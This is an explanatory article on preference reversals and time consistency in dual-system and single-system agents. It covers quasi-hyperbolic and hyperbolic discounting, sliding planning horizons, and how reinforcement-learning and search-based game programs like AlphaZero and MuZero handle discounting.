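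For choices like this one, the model matches quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The condition above is equivalent to 2γ/(1 + ψ) ≥ 1, so the agent acts as if it multiplied every delayed reward by an extra penalty factor β = 1/(1 + ψ). A ψ of 1 gives the β of one half used in the earlier example with $100 and $110.

The agent doesn't necessarily abandon any plans, though. The long-run self discounts exponentially and takes future control costs into account from the start. If ψ is 1 and the agent can't bind itself, it expects in advance to take the 1, and it does. It chooses the 2 in advance only when that choice is binding, because binding itself early avoids the control cost. Fudenberg and Levine therefore call the time inconsistency "apparent". An experimenter who runs the common-delay test with binding choices would see a reversal, so it would be worth also asking what the agent expects to do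 if nothing binds it.

The same model explains why people keep money out of reach. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the short-run self could spend all of the agent's wealth at any time. The best fraction of wealth to save each period is then

γ / (1 + ψ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.95 and no control cost, the agent saves 95% of its wealth. With ψ = 2 it saves only about 86%, because holding back carries a high control cost when so much money is available. Fudenberg and Levine then add a bank, where the agent can't consume anything, and a nightclub, where it can. At the bank, the long-run self withdraws only the cash it wants to spend. The short-run self later spends all of it at the nightclub, so the agent saves 95% without exercising any self-control. But if the agent unexpectedly receives a small sum at the nightclub, it spends all of it, whereas it would save most of the same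 sum if the money arrived in its bank account.

A weakness of this model is that the short-run self cares only about the current period, so an empty period between a decision and its reward eliminates the control cost. A modeler who divides time into seconds would therefore get different predictions from one who divides it into days. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, show that this excessive sensitivity to timing goes away if the short-run self looks at least a little ahead.

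### Donut or kale

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) also gives the impatient system some foresight, and extends the model to long sequences of decisions. Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking "system 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "system 2". In this paper, system 1 suggests an action and system 2 can override it, but overriding incurs a penalty.

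The two systems can have different rewards as well as different discount factors. Peysakhovich suggests that this difference could come from how they learn. A system that learns directly from experience soon learns that donuts are delicious, but the harm from breaking a diet comes too late for it to link that harm to eating them. A system that plans with a model of the world can take that harm into account. The paper doesn't simulate this learning, and it computes both systems' values with the same planning methods, so System 1 represents the goals of a fast policy but not its speed.

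In the simplest example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1's reward, r₁, is 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale. System 2's reward, r₂, is −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. If a* is the action that system 1 values most, the control cost of taking action a is

ψ(r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

The person chooses the action with the highest value of r₂(a) minus this cost. System 1's favorite is the donut, so choosing it costs nothing and it has a value of −1. Choosing the kale costs ψ, so it has a value of 1 − ψ. The person therefore chooses kale if

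1 − ψ ≥ −1, that is, if ψ ≤ 2

Now suppose the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow. System 2 multiplies its rewards by γ₂, and system 1 multiplies its rewards by γ₁. The donut is worth −γ₂ and the kale is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the person chooses kale if

γ₂ − ψγ₁ ≥ −γ₂, that is, if ψ ≤ 2γ₂/γ₁

With γ₂ = 0.99 and γ₁ = 0.6, the limit is 3.3. A person whose ψ is between 2 and 3.3 will order kale for tomorrow but eat a donut today. Each further day of delay multiplies the limit by γ₂/γ₁, or 1.65:

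| Days until the snack | Chooses kale if ψ is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 5.45 |
| 3 | 8.98 |

If the discount factors were equal, the limit would be 2 at every delay, and the person would never reverse, however much the two systems disagreed about food.

System 1's highest-valued option, a*, is the same whichever snack the person chooses, so the term ψr₁(a*) doesn't affect the comparison. Maximizing r₂(a) minus the control cost therefore gives the same choice as maximizing the weighted sum r₂(a) + ψr₁(a), in which system 1 has ψ times the weight of system 2. A linear control cost leads to the same reversals as adding two discounted values.

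But the control cost does affect how much an option is worth. Suppose a café will have kale tomorrow only if the person pays for it today. If ψ is 1.5, choosing kale tomorrow is worth −0.5 after the control cost, compared with −1 for the donut. Having kale available is therefore worth only 0.5, even though system 2 values kale 2 more than a donut. If ψ is above 2, having kale available is worth nothing, because the person would eat the donut anyway.

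### Walking around the donut

When an agent makes a series of choices, the cost of overriding system 1 depends on what system 1 expects to happen afterward. Peysakhovich considers two possibilities.

A naive system 1 assumes that it will get its way from the next step onward. Let Q₁(a) be the total discounted reward that it expects from action a on that assumption. At each step, the agent gets

r₂(a) − ψ(Q₁(a*) − Q₁(a))

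and it discounts the sequence of these amounts by γ₂. This is an ordinary planning problem with one discount factor. The agent can solve it with standard methods, and the solution is time-consistent.

A sophisticated system 1 correctly predicts what the agent will do later. If V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' values for a whole policy, and V₁* is system 1's value for its own favorite policy, the agent tries to maximize

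V₂ − ψ(V₁* − V₁)

V₁* is a constant for any given state, so the agent again maximizes a weighted sum, V₂ + ψV₁, and may not keep to its plans. "Naive" and "sophisticated" here describe what system 1 expects system 2 to do, not whether the agent as a whole foresees its own reversals.

Peysakhovich compared these agents in a grid world, a simulated board on which the agent moves one square at a time. One square has a donut and another has a kale smoothie, and the game ends when the agent reaches either. The rewards are the same as before, with γ₂ = 0.99, γ₁ = 0.6 and ψ = 5. Starting from a corner, system 1 alone would go to the donut, and system 2 alone would take the shortest path to the kale. Both combined agents reach the kale by a longer path that avoids the donut. The agent with a sophisticated system 1 stays one step away from the donut, while the agent with a naive system 1 stays much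 farther away.

Peysakhovich illustrates the difference between a naive and a sophisticated system 1 with a two-stage game. The agent can stop or go at each stage, and it gets a donut if it goes both times. Suppose the agent will incur the control cost and stop at the second stage. A sophisticated system 1 predicts this, so it expects no donut even if the agent goes at the first stage. The agent can then stop at the first stage without a control cost. A naive system 1 still expects the donut, so stopping at the first stage also incurs a control cost.

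In the grid world, an agent with a naive system 1 likewise incurs a penalty every time it moves away from the donut. The paper doesn't report the size of these penalties, but they can be calculated from Peysakhovich's parameters, assuming that an item d moves away gets d steps of discounting. The penalty for moving one square further from the donut is then 1.92 when the donut is one move away, 1.15 at two moves, 0.69 at three and 0.41 at four. If a route passes two moves from the donut and then leads well away from it, the penalties add up to nearly 2.9, which is more than the agent gains by ending up with kale (about 2). If the route never comes closer than three moves, the total is at most about 1.7, so the detour is worthwhile. The extra distance matters little, because with γ₂ = 0.99 each extra step reduces the value of the kale by only 1%.

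The sophisticated version needs a smaller gap. According to the table of limits, an agent with ψ = 5 will take a donut one move away, because 5 is above 3.30, but will leave a donut two moves away, because 5 is below 5.45. (These limits are slightly too high when the kale is further away than the donut.) The agent can therefore walk past safely as long as it stays at least two moves from the donut.

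Peysakhovich finds the naive assumption more psychologically plausible but regards the question as open. Experiments could help settle it, since the two assumptions predict very different routes.

### An algorithm that settles on the worst plan

To find a policy for the sophisticated version, Peysakhovich adapts value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly improves its estimates of how much each state is worth. The algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each system, V₁ and V₂, and starts with arbitrary numbers. It then repeats these steps for every state until the estimates stop changing:

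1. For each action, add system 1's immediate reward to γ₁ times V₁ for the next state. Call the result Q₁.
2. Do the same for system 2, using γ₂ and V₂, to get Q₂.
3. Find the action with the highest value of ψQ₁ + Q₂.
4. Set V₁ and V₂ for the state to that action's Q₁ and Q₂.

Peysakhovich writes that each round improves the policy, as measured by the combined value V₂ + ψV₁, and that the algorithm therefore converges to the optimal policy in a finite problem.

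The procrastinating agent makes a good test, because it has only one state and two actions. The following check is not from the paper. Let play be system 1's reward (0.5 a day, with γ₁ = 0.5) and work be system 2's reward (0.3 a day, with γ₂ = 0.9), and set ψ = 1. In step 3, the value of playing is

0.5 + 0.5V₁ + 0.9V₂

and the value of working is

0.3 + 0.5V₁ + 0.9V₂

Playing is always ahead by 0.2, so the algorithm chooses it in every round, whatever the starting estimates. It settles on playing forever, which has a combined value of 1.00, although working forever is worth 3.00.

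If the starting estimates are the correct values for working forever, we can watch the combined value fall:

| Round | V₁ | V₂ | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.19 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

After n rounds, the estimates give the value of playing for n days and then working forever. The first round is an improvement, since one day of play followed by constant work is the best plan. But each later round adds another day of play before the work starts.

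Ordinary value iteration avoids this problem because it uses the same weights for today's choice and tomorrow's. Here, the agent counts play and work equally when it chooses tomorrow's action. But in today's values, tomorrow's play has a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work 0.9. An action that looks best tomorrow can therefore make today's plan worse.

Peysakhovich's claim of optimality therefore fails in general, even if we consider only stationary policies, since constant work is one of them. The claim holds when the discount factors are equal, because the combined value then behaves like that of a single agent. It can also hold for some values of ψ when the factors differ. In this example, the algorithm correctly chooses constant work if ψ is below 0.6.

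When the algorithm converges, it has found a policy that the agent has no reason to depart from on any single day, provided it will follow the same policy on all later days. Economists call this an equilibrium between the agent's present and future selves. If the agent will always play from tomorrow onward, playing today gives a combined value of 1.00 and working today gives 0.80, so it plays. Unlike the naive procrastinator, which played because it wrongly expected to work tomorrow, this agent plays even though it correctly expects to play tomorrow too.

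*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) considers a general class of control problems and notes that, under time inconsistency, repeated attempts to improve a policy can make it worse. The usual convergence proofs then fail because they require the policy's value to rise with every round, and the sensible target becomes an equilibrium instead of a maximum.

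A better algorithm couldn't fully solve the problem if it still looked for a stationary policy. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that when an agent adds up rewards with different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy that comes close to the best plan, even with finitely many states and actions and even if the policy can randomize. For example, if the procrastinating agent plays with probability p every day, its policy is worth 3 − 2p, so no stationary policy is worth more than 3.00, while the best plan is worth 3.20.

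The grid-world results can still be useful for predicting how a person with conflicting goals behaves, because an equilibrium may be more realistic than the best plan, which the person might not carry out. But a designer who uses the algorithm to choose a robot's policy could end up with one much worse than the best available.

### Handing over control

In all of these models, both systems influence every choice. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain instead relies on whichever system's value estimates are more certain. One system is a planner that works out the value of an action by searching through its possible consequences. The other stores a value for each action in each situation and looks it up. These two systems differ in how much computation they need, unlike systems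 1 and 2 in Peysakhovich's model.

Both systems start with no knowledge and learn from experience. The planner makes better use of limited experience, but each step of its search adds some error. Looking up a stored value avoids this error, but stored values take longer to become accurate. For each action, the model uses whichever system's estimate has the lower variance.

Daw and colleagues wanted to explain experiments in which rats learned to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. Experimenters then made the food less attractive, for instance by feeding the rats beforehand, and tested whether they still pressed the lever. Moderately trained rats pressed it less, which suggests planning, since a planner considers which food an action will produce. Extensively trained rats kept pressing, as we would expect if they relied on stored values. However, even these rats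 entered the magazine less often after the food lost its value.

The simulated agent behaved in the same way. After long training, it relied on stored values for the lever press, which is further from the food and requires more search, but it still used the planner to enter the magazine. Daw and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on magazine entry as somewhat less persuasive than the rest.

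This kind of handover doesn't produce impatience by itself. Both systems estimate the probability of eventually getting the food, and neither discounts it for delay. Daw and colleagues contrast their model, in which the systems are "pursuing identical rational ends", with theories in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one.

A handover can cause a preference reversal if the systems also have different discount factors. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, suggest that a patient, deliberative system might control choices made in advance, while a more impatient, habitual one takes over when the choice arrives. For example, suppose the planner has γ = 0.95 and controls the agent until the smaller reward is one step away. A fast policy that acts as if γ were 0.5 then takes over. The agent again chooses between 10 and a reward of 15 three steps later:

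| Steps until the 10 | In control | Value of 10 / value of 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Planner | 7.74 / 9.95 | 15 |
| 2 | Planner | 9.03 / 11.61 | 15 |
| 1 | Fast policy | 5.00 / 0.94 | 10 |
| 0 | Fast policy | 10.00 / 1.88 | 10 |

Neither part changes its ranking, and the agent never adds their values or incurs a control cost. Its preference reverses only because a different part makes the decision, as with the vacuum cleaner in the hallway.

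The order of the handover matters because an agent controlled by the fast policy at a distance and by the planner nearby would start out preferring the 10 and later switch to the 15. Kurth-Nelson and Redish cite Daw and colleagues for the idea that habits take over near the choice, where there is less uncertainty. But in the simulations of well-trained rats, the planner kept control of the action closest to the food, and stored values controlled the earlier one. If the stored values were also more impatient, that arrangement would produce the opposite of the usual reversal. Kurth-Nelson and Redish avoid this difficulty in their other suggestion, that an imminent reward might trigger an automatic tendency to approach it, which temporarily adds to its value.

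An experimenter can distinguish a handover from a control cost by changing the size of the rewards. The agent in the table switches its preference when the 10 goes from two steps away to one, because control then passes from the planner to the fast policy. It would switch at the same point if the larger reward were 12 instead of 15, since the planner would still prefer the larger reward and the fast policy would still prefer the 10. If the same two parts instead shared every choice, with a linear control cost and ψ = 1, the agent would prefer to wait for a reward of 15 whenever the 10 is at least two steps away, but for a reward of 12 only when the 10 is at least six steps away.

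## Reversals in agents with only one system

In dual-system models, an agent drops its plans because its two systems have different preferences. An agent with a single system can also drop its plans, as the hyperbolic discounter did in the first example. Some single-system agents do so without discounting at all, while others discount hyperbolically but keep every plan they make.

### A planning window that moves

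Suppose a prize is worth 1 at first and grows by 1 for every step the agent leaves it unclaimed. The agent can claim it only once. The agent has no fast policy, only a planner that gives full weight to any reward within the next ten steps and ignores anything later.

At the start, the best plan the planner can find is to wait ten steps and claim 11. One step later, the prize is worth 2, and the window now includes the step at which it will be worth 12. The planner therefore delays the claim by one step, and does so again at every later step. The agent never claims the prize because it always plans to claim it at the edge of its window.

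A sliding horizon is a planning window of fixed length that moves forward with the agent. The table compares it with a window that always ends at step 10.

| Step | Prize now | Plan with a sliding horizon | Plan with a fixed end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Claim 11 at step 10 | Claim 11 at step 10 |
| 1 | 2 | Claim 12 at step 11 | Claim 11 at step 10 |
| 5 | 6 | Claim 16 at step 15 | Claim 11 at step 10 |
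| 10 | 11 | Claim 21 at step 20 | Claim 11 now |

When an agent plans up to a fixed end date, no new steps enter its planning period as time passes, so the original plan stays the best one. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) give their agents a fixed lifetime for this reason in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. The drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting*, is that designers have to know the lifetime in advance. The agent also ignores everything after the end date, so a vacuum cleaner whose lifetime ended at midnight would have no reason to save charge for the morning.

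The common-delay test detects the sliding horizon, but the reversal is the opposite of the usual one. The planner prefers the smaller reward from a distance and switches to the larger one as both get closer. For example, the planner might choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 three steps later. If the 10 is at most seven steps away, both rewards are inside the window and the planner chooses the 15. If the 10 is eight to ten steps away, the 15 is outside the window and the planner chooses the 10.

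The problem also arises when the prize has an upper limit. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, the prize is worth 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, and the planner considers only the current step and the next. It waits forever and earns nothing. An exponential discounter eventually claims the prize, because the gain from waiting shrinks while the discount for each step stays the same. In the first example, a planner with a ten-step window would stop waiting if it also discounted with γ = 0.9, because once the prize reaches 10, waiting one more step is worth only 0.9 × 11 = 9.9.

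Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, so their horizon slides forward with each move. Some also add a learned estimate of what lies beyond it. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

### The condition for keeping a plan

Strotz's theorem covers agents that weight a reward only by how far away it is. Lattimore and Hutter also let the weights depend on the agent's age. Write d_τ(b) for the weight that the agent, at time τ, gives to a reward due on date b. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each τ, there is a constant α_τ such that

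d_τ(b) = α_τ × d₀(b) for every date b from τ onward

An agent avoids reversals only if the weights on all the remaining dates change by the same factor, as Strotz required. If two rewards at different dates are equally valuable to the agent at the start, and the ratio of their weights later changes, the agent will come to prefer one of them. Had the other reward been slightly larger, the agent would have preferred it at the start and then switched.

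The sliding horizon does not meet this condition. At step 0, dates 10 and 11 have weights of 1 and 0, but at step 1 both have a weight of 1. A fixed end date meets the condition because the weights on the remaining dates never change.

If the weights depend only on delay, each step forward in time replaces the weight for a delay of D with the weight for a delay of D − 1. Time consistency then requires the ratio of these two weights to be the same at every D, so the discount curve must be exponential, as Strotz found. But if the weights can also depend on the agent's age, the agent can start with any discount curve, including a hyperbola, and be time-consistent as long as it keeps the weights it first assigned to each date.

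Small departures from the condition do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter define an agent's loss as how far its behavior falls short of its best original plan, judged by its original weights. They show that this loss has a limit that depends on how much the weights change over time. For an agent with γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a sliding horizon of 50 steps, the limit is about 0.09, whereas a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10. With a ten-step horizon, the formula guarantees only that the loss is no more than about 4.3.

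### Later selves as players

For an agent that knows its weights will change, Lattimore and Hutter suggest treating each future self as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the outcome by its own weights. In their example, an agent can take a reward of 4 on the first day and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 on the second day, or take 1 on the second day and 3 on the third. On the first day, the agent weights rewards on the three days by 2, 1 and 2. On the second day, it weights rewards on the two remaining days by 3 and 1.

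| Rewards | Value on day 1 | Value on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then stop | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues on the first day because it expects to get the outcome worth 9. On the second day it changes its mind and gets the outcome that was worth only 5. An agent that works backward from the second day's choice predicts this and takes the 4.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game always has at least one equilibrium of the kind that Peysakhovich's algorithm settles on, but there may be several. With the growing prize and a ten-step window, there are eleven, each of which allows a claim at every eleventh step. A self at one of those steps claims the prize because the next opportunity is outside its window. Every other self waits because a larger prize is coming within ten steps. The agent gets anything from 1 to 11, depending on which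 equilibrium it follows.

The first self would prefer the equilibrium that yields 11, but the theory doesn't guarantee that later selves will follow it. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to use time-consistent weights.

### Hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action. The usual methods calculate an action's value from the value of the next state, multiplied by a fixed discount factor. Hyperbolic discounting has no fixed factor, so these methods don't apply directly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got around this by combining exponential curves, which can average to a hyperbola. Their network has one shared part that processes the agent's observations and a separate set of value estimates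 for each of several discount factors. The agent adds up the estimates with fixed weights and takes the action with the highest total.

They first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end, and the agent faces an unknown risk of dying at each step. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single discount factor. But an agent in Pathworld makes only one decision, so it cannot abandon a plan.

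Fedus and colleagues then tested the hyperbolic agent on 19 Atari video games, and it did better than a strong standard agent in 14. However, another agent that learned the same set of estimates but acted on an exponentially discounted one did about equally well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning several estimates at once, which helps the network represent the game, rather than from hyperbolic choices. Some later agents also combine several discount factors. For instance, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses ten, with weights that depend on the agent's state.

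The problem with fixed weights appears in longer tasks. Consider an agent at the entrance to a corridor, with a reward of 10 in a side room ten steps away and a reward of 15 three steps further on. With k = 1, this is the hyperbolic agent's choice from the first example. At the entrance, the agent plans to walk past the side room and take the 15. When it reaches the side room, it takes the 10 because it applies the same weights again, starting from the present step.

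Like the procrastinating agent, this one needs memory to carry out its plan. The best plan is for the agent to take the 10 if it started at the side room but keep going if it started at the entrance. A stationary policy that depends only on the agent's location must choose the same action in both cases.

### Policies that depend on time

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, solve this problem by making both the value estimates and the policy depend on time. They work in continuous time and train a network that takes the time and the state as inputs. If s(b) is the weight the agent gives at the start to a reward on date b, then at time τ it gives that reward a weight of s(b)/s(τ). This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition with α_τ = 1/s(τ).

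The version with separate steps is easier to follow. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, write the value of an action at time τ as

Q_τ(state, action) = reward + [s(τ+1)/s(τ)] × (best value of Q_{τ+1} in the next state)

The equation is the standard one with a discount factor that varies with time. For a hyperbola with k = 1, the factor is 1/2 for the first step and rises to 10/11 for the tenth. When the agent reaches the side room after ten steps, the next three factors are 11/12, 12/13 and 13/14, which multiply to 11/14. The reward of 15 is therefore worth 11.79, so the agent walks past the reward of 10. An agent with fixed weights would use 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 again, which multiply to 1/4.

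Both papers criticize stationary policies for failing to represent preference reversals. They mean that an agent should be able to choose differently between "10 now" and "15 in three steps" depending on how much time has passed. The term can be confusing because, in the corridor, this ability prevents the agent from changing its ranking of two dated rewards.

Moghimi and colleagues also adapt the method that combines several discount factors. They change the weights, rather than keeping them fixed, using the rule that Millner and Heal derived for groups and Pitis for artificial agents, and rescale them to add up to 1. The same remedy therefore works whether the exponential discounters are separate systems or just a way to approximate a single discount curve.

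A practical difficulty remains because a hyperbola falls so slowly that a steady reward lasting forever has infinite value. The discount factor also approaches 1, where the usual proofs that learning converges no longer apply. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the factor below 1, so that the curve eventually becomes exponential. The agent stays time-consistent because the cap is part of its plan from the start.

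### Time and risk in a grid world

Moghimi and colleagues use a small grid world to show how discounting interacts with attitudes toward risk. The agent starts in one corner of an 8×8 grid and can move only up or right. Six cells on the diagonal contain rewards, and reaching any of them ends the game. Five of the rewards are gambles with two equally likely outcomes:

| Cell | Moves needed | Possible rewards |
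|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 or 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 70 or 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 40 or 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 for certain |
| 5 | 10 | 70 or 20 |
| 6 | 12 | 40 or 30 |

A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at the average of its discounted outcomes G. A risk-averse agent uses the entropic risk measure, −(1/β) × log(average of e^(−βG)), which gives more weight to bad outcomes when β is larger. Moghimi and colleagues calculated the value of each cell exactly, without training an agent. Each combination of discounting and risk attitude has a different best cell:

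| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Cell 2 | Cell 1 |
| Averse, β = 0.5 | Cell 3 | Cell 5 |
| Averse, β = 1.5 | Cell 4 | Cell 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier reward and both risk-averse agents choose a later one. The exponential agent loses 20% of a reward's value with each step of delay. The hyperbolic agent loses 50% with the first step and 33% with the second, but less than 20% with each step from the fifth onward, so it is less willing to start waiting but more willing to extend a long wait.

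These are the best plans at the start, and an agent that recalculates as it goes may not keep to them, even if it discounts exponentially. The following figures are not from the paper, but use its rewards and formulas. They show the values for the exponential agent with β = 0.5 if it restarts its discounting at every step:

| Moves made | Value of cell 3 | Value of cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.65 | 4.19 |
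| 1 | 5.48 | 5.24 |
| 2 | 6.51 | 6.55 |

The agent sets out for cell 3 but switches to cell 4 after two moves. The discounted value of a reward grows as the agent gets closer to it, and this measure of risk penalizes a large gamble proportionally more than a small one. Exponential discounting therefore ensures time consistency only if multiplying all the rewards by the same number leaves the agent's ranking of its options unchanged. Moghimi and colleagues avoid the problem by having the agent track the time and its past rewards, and judge every choice by its effect on the total reward, discounted to the start.

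Moghimi and colleagues also simulate an investor who can buy a cheaper goal halfway through a 30-period plan, or a more expensive goal worth twice as much at the end. The risk-neutral investor bought the early goal in 43.8% of simulations with hyperbolic discounting, compared with 27.5% with exponential discounting (γ = 0.99). Impatience is enough to explain this difference, although they attribute it to both impatience and preference reversals. Over the 15 periods between the two goals, hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's weight by 30%, while exponential discounting reduces it by only 14%.

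### The Atari results

Moghimi and colleagues tested their time-dependent weights on 50 Atari games, using ten discount factors to approximate a hyperbola with k = 0.05. They trained each agent three times per game and compared its average score with those of several others:

| Compared with | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, as in Fedus and colleagues | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
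| Fixed weights, with the time as an input | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| Ten discount factors, acting on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One discount factor, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The mean improvement over fixed weights was 39.89%, or 15.73% when the fixed-weight agent also received the time. The second comparison is fairer because both agents have the same information and differ only in their weights. Roughly half of the original improvement probably came from knowing the time.

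The remaining improvement may come from the time-consistent agent being more patient for most of the game, rather than from keeping to plans. With k = 0.05, its discount factor for the next step rises from 0.952 at the start of a game to about 0.992 after 100 steps, while that of the agent with fixed weights stays at 0.952. The agent that acts on the largest discount factor is patient throughout and still did worse, but it didn't receive the time as an input. A better test would count how often each agent abandoned a plan, which game scores don't measure.

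### When the risk is unknown

An agent may discount a distant reward because something could go wrong in the meantime, not only because it is impatient. Sozou showed in 1998 how this kind of caution can produce a hyperbolic discount curve, and Fedus and colleagues take up that argument.

Suppose a reward may disappear before the agent collects it, and the risk per unit of time, called the hazard rate, is a constant λ. The probability that the reward survives for t steps is e^(−λt). An agent that knows λ should therefore discount exponentially, with γ = e^(−λ). An agent that doesn't know λ should average over the possible values, weighted by their probabilities p(λ):

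s(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ

If p(λ) is an exponential distribution with mean k, this average is the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt).

Now suppose τ steps have passed and the reward is still there. This is evidence that the hazard rate is low. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new probabilities are

p(λ | survival to τ) = p(λ) e^(−λτ) / s(τ)

To find the probability of surviving another t steps, we average e^(−λt) over these new probabilities:

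∫ p(λ) e^(−λτ) e^(−λt) dλ / s(τ) = s(τ + t) / s(τ)

Schultheis and colleagues use this same weight. For the hyperbola it equals 1/(1 + k′t), where k′ = k/(1 + kτ). The agent still discounts hyperbolically after τ steps, but along a flatter curve.

If a reward S is due on date a and a larger reward L on date b, the ratio of their values at time τ is

(S × s(a)/s(τ)) / (L × s(b)/s(τ)) = (S × s(a)) / (L × s(b))

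The current time τ cancels out, so the ranking never changes. The table shows this for the corridor with k = 1, where the reward of 10 is due at step 10 and the reward of 15 at step 13.

| Step | Estimated risk of loss in the next step | Bayesian agent: value of 10 / value of 15 | Agent that restarts its curve: value of 10 / value of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.91 / 1.07 | 0.91 / 1.07 |
| 5 | 14% | 5.45 / 6.43 | 1.67 / 1.67 |
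| 8 | 10% | 8.18 / 9.64 | 3.33 / 2.50 |
| 10 | 8% | 10.00 / 11.79 | 10.00 / 3.75 |

Both agents start with the same hyperbolic curve, but only the one that restarts the curve reverses. If the hazard is real, the reversal also reduces the agent's expected reward, calculated at the entrance, from 1.07 to 0.91, or by about 15%.

The hyperbola depends on the hazard rate persisting, and an agent can learn about a persistent hazard by surviving. If the environment instead drew a new hazard rate at every step from the same distribution, the agent could learn nothing about future hazards from its past survival. But its average chance of surviving each step would then be 1/(1 + k), so it should discount exponentially.

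The Bayesian agent still fails the same-day version of the common-delay test, because its discount curve at any one moment is a hyperbola. An experimenter can tell it apart from an inconsistent agent only by waiting and asking again, without resetting the agent's memory.

Uncertainty about risk explains less convincingly why Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons reversed their choices. After months of sessions in which the apparatus delivered the grain, a bird that updated its beliefs in a Bayesian way should have seen almost no risk in waiting another four seconds. Yet four of the six birds went back to the small reward when it was again almost immediate. The two that kept choosing the large reward fit the Bayesian account better.

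## Trained agents that pair a policy with search

Many of the strongest game-playing programs combine a fast policy, a neural network that suggests promising moves, with a planner, a search that works out what would follow from each move. This resembles the two systems in models of human self-control. But the network and the search usually agree on whether to take a nearby reward or wait for a larger one, because the network learns by imitating the search and the two share an objective. Any difference in how they rank earlier and later rewards has to come from their design or training.

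### How search and policy train each other

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a training method called expert iteration. They call the network the apprentice and the search the expert, and compare them to human intuition and deliberate reasoning. Training repeats four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which produces a set of positions.
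2. In each position, the expert searches for a better move than the apprentice would have made.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches.

The expert is a Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates thousands of continuations from the current position, spends more of them on moves that have done well so far, and then picks the move it has tried most often. The apprentice guides the search by giving a bonus to moves it assigns a high probability. The bonus for a move shrinks each time the search tries it, so a long search can override the apprentice's initial estimate when that estimate is wrong.

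Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They first trained an apprentice to imitate an unguided search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. When the apprentice guided the search, the combination beat the unguided search in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations without guidance gave a win rate of only 56%.

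AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, learns in a similar way. Its network has two outputs: a probability p(a) for each move a, and an estimate v of the game's final result. The search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore and the estimate v to evaluate the positions where it stops. When a game ends, its result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

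(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. (A further term keeps the network's parameters small.) The first part pulls the estimate toward the actual result, and the second pulls the fast policy toward the search's choice. Since the search also chose the moves that led to the result, everything in the loop serves the same objective.

AlphaZero can't be impatient, because it doesn't discount. A win is worth 1 whether it takes ten moves or a hundred. Its successor MuZero also plays games that give points along the way. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues set its discount factor to 0.997 for Atari games, so a reward about 230 steps away gets half the weight of an immediate one. For a simulated path of l steps with predicted rewards r, the search calculates

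r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(l−1) × r_l + γ^l × v

where v is the network's estimate of the value at the end of the path. To train that estimate, MuZero uses the rewards u that it actually received over n steps:

u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ^(n−1) × u_n + γ^n × ν

Here ν is the search's estimate of the value n steps later. Both formulas contain the same γ, so the search gives a reward at any given delay the same weight as the network does.

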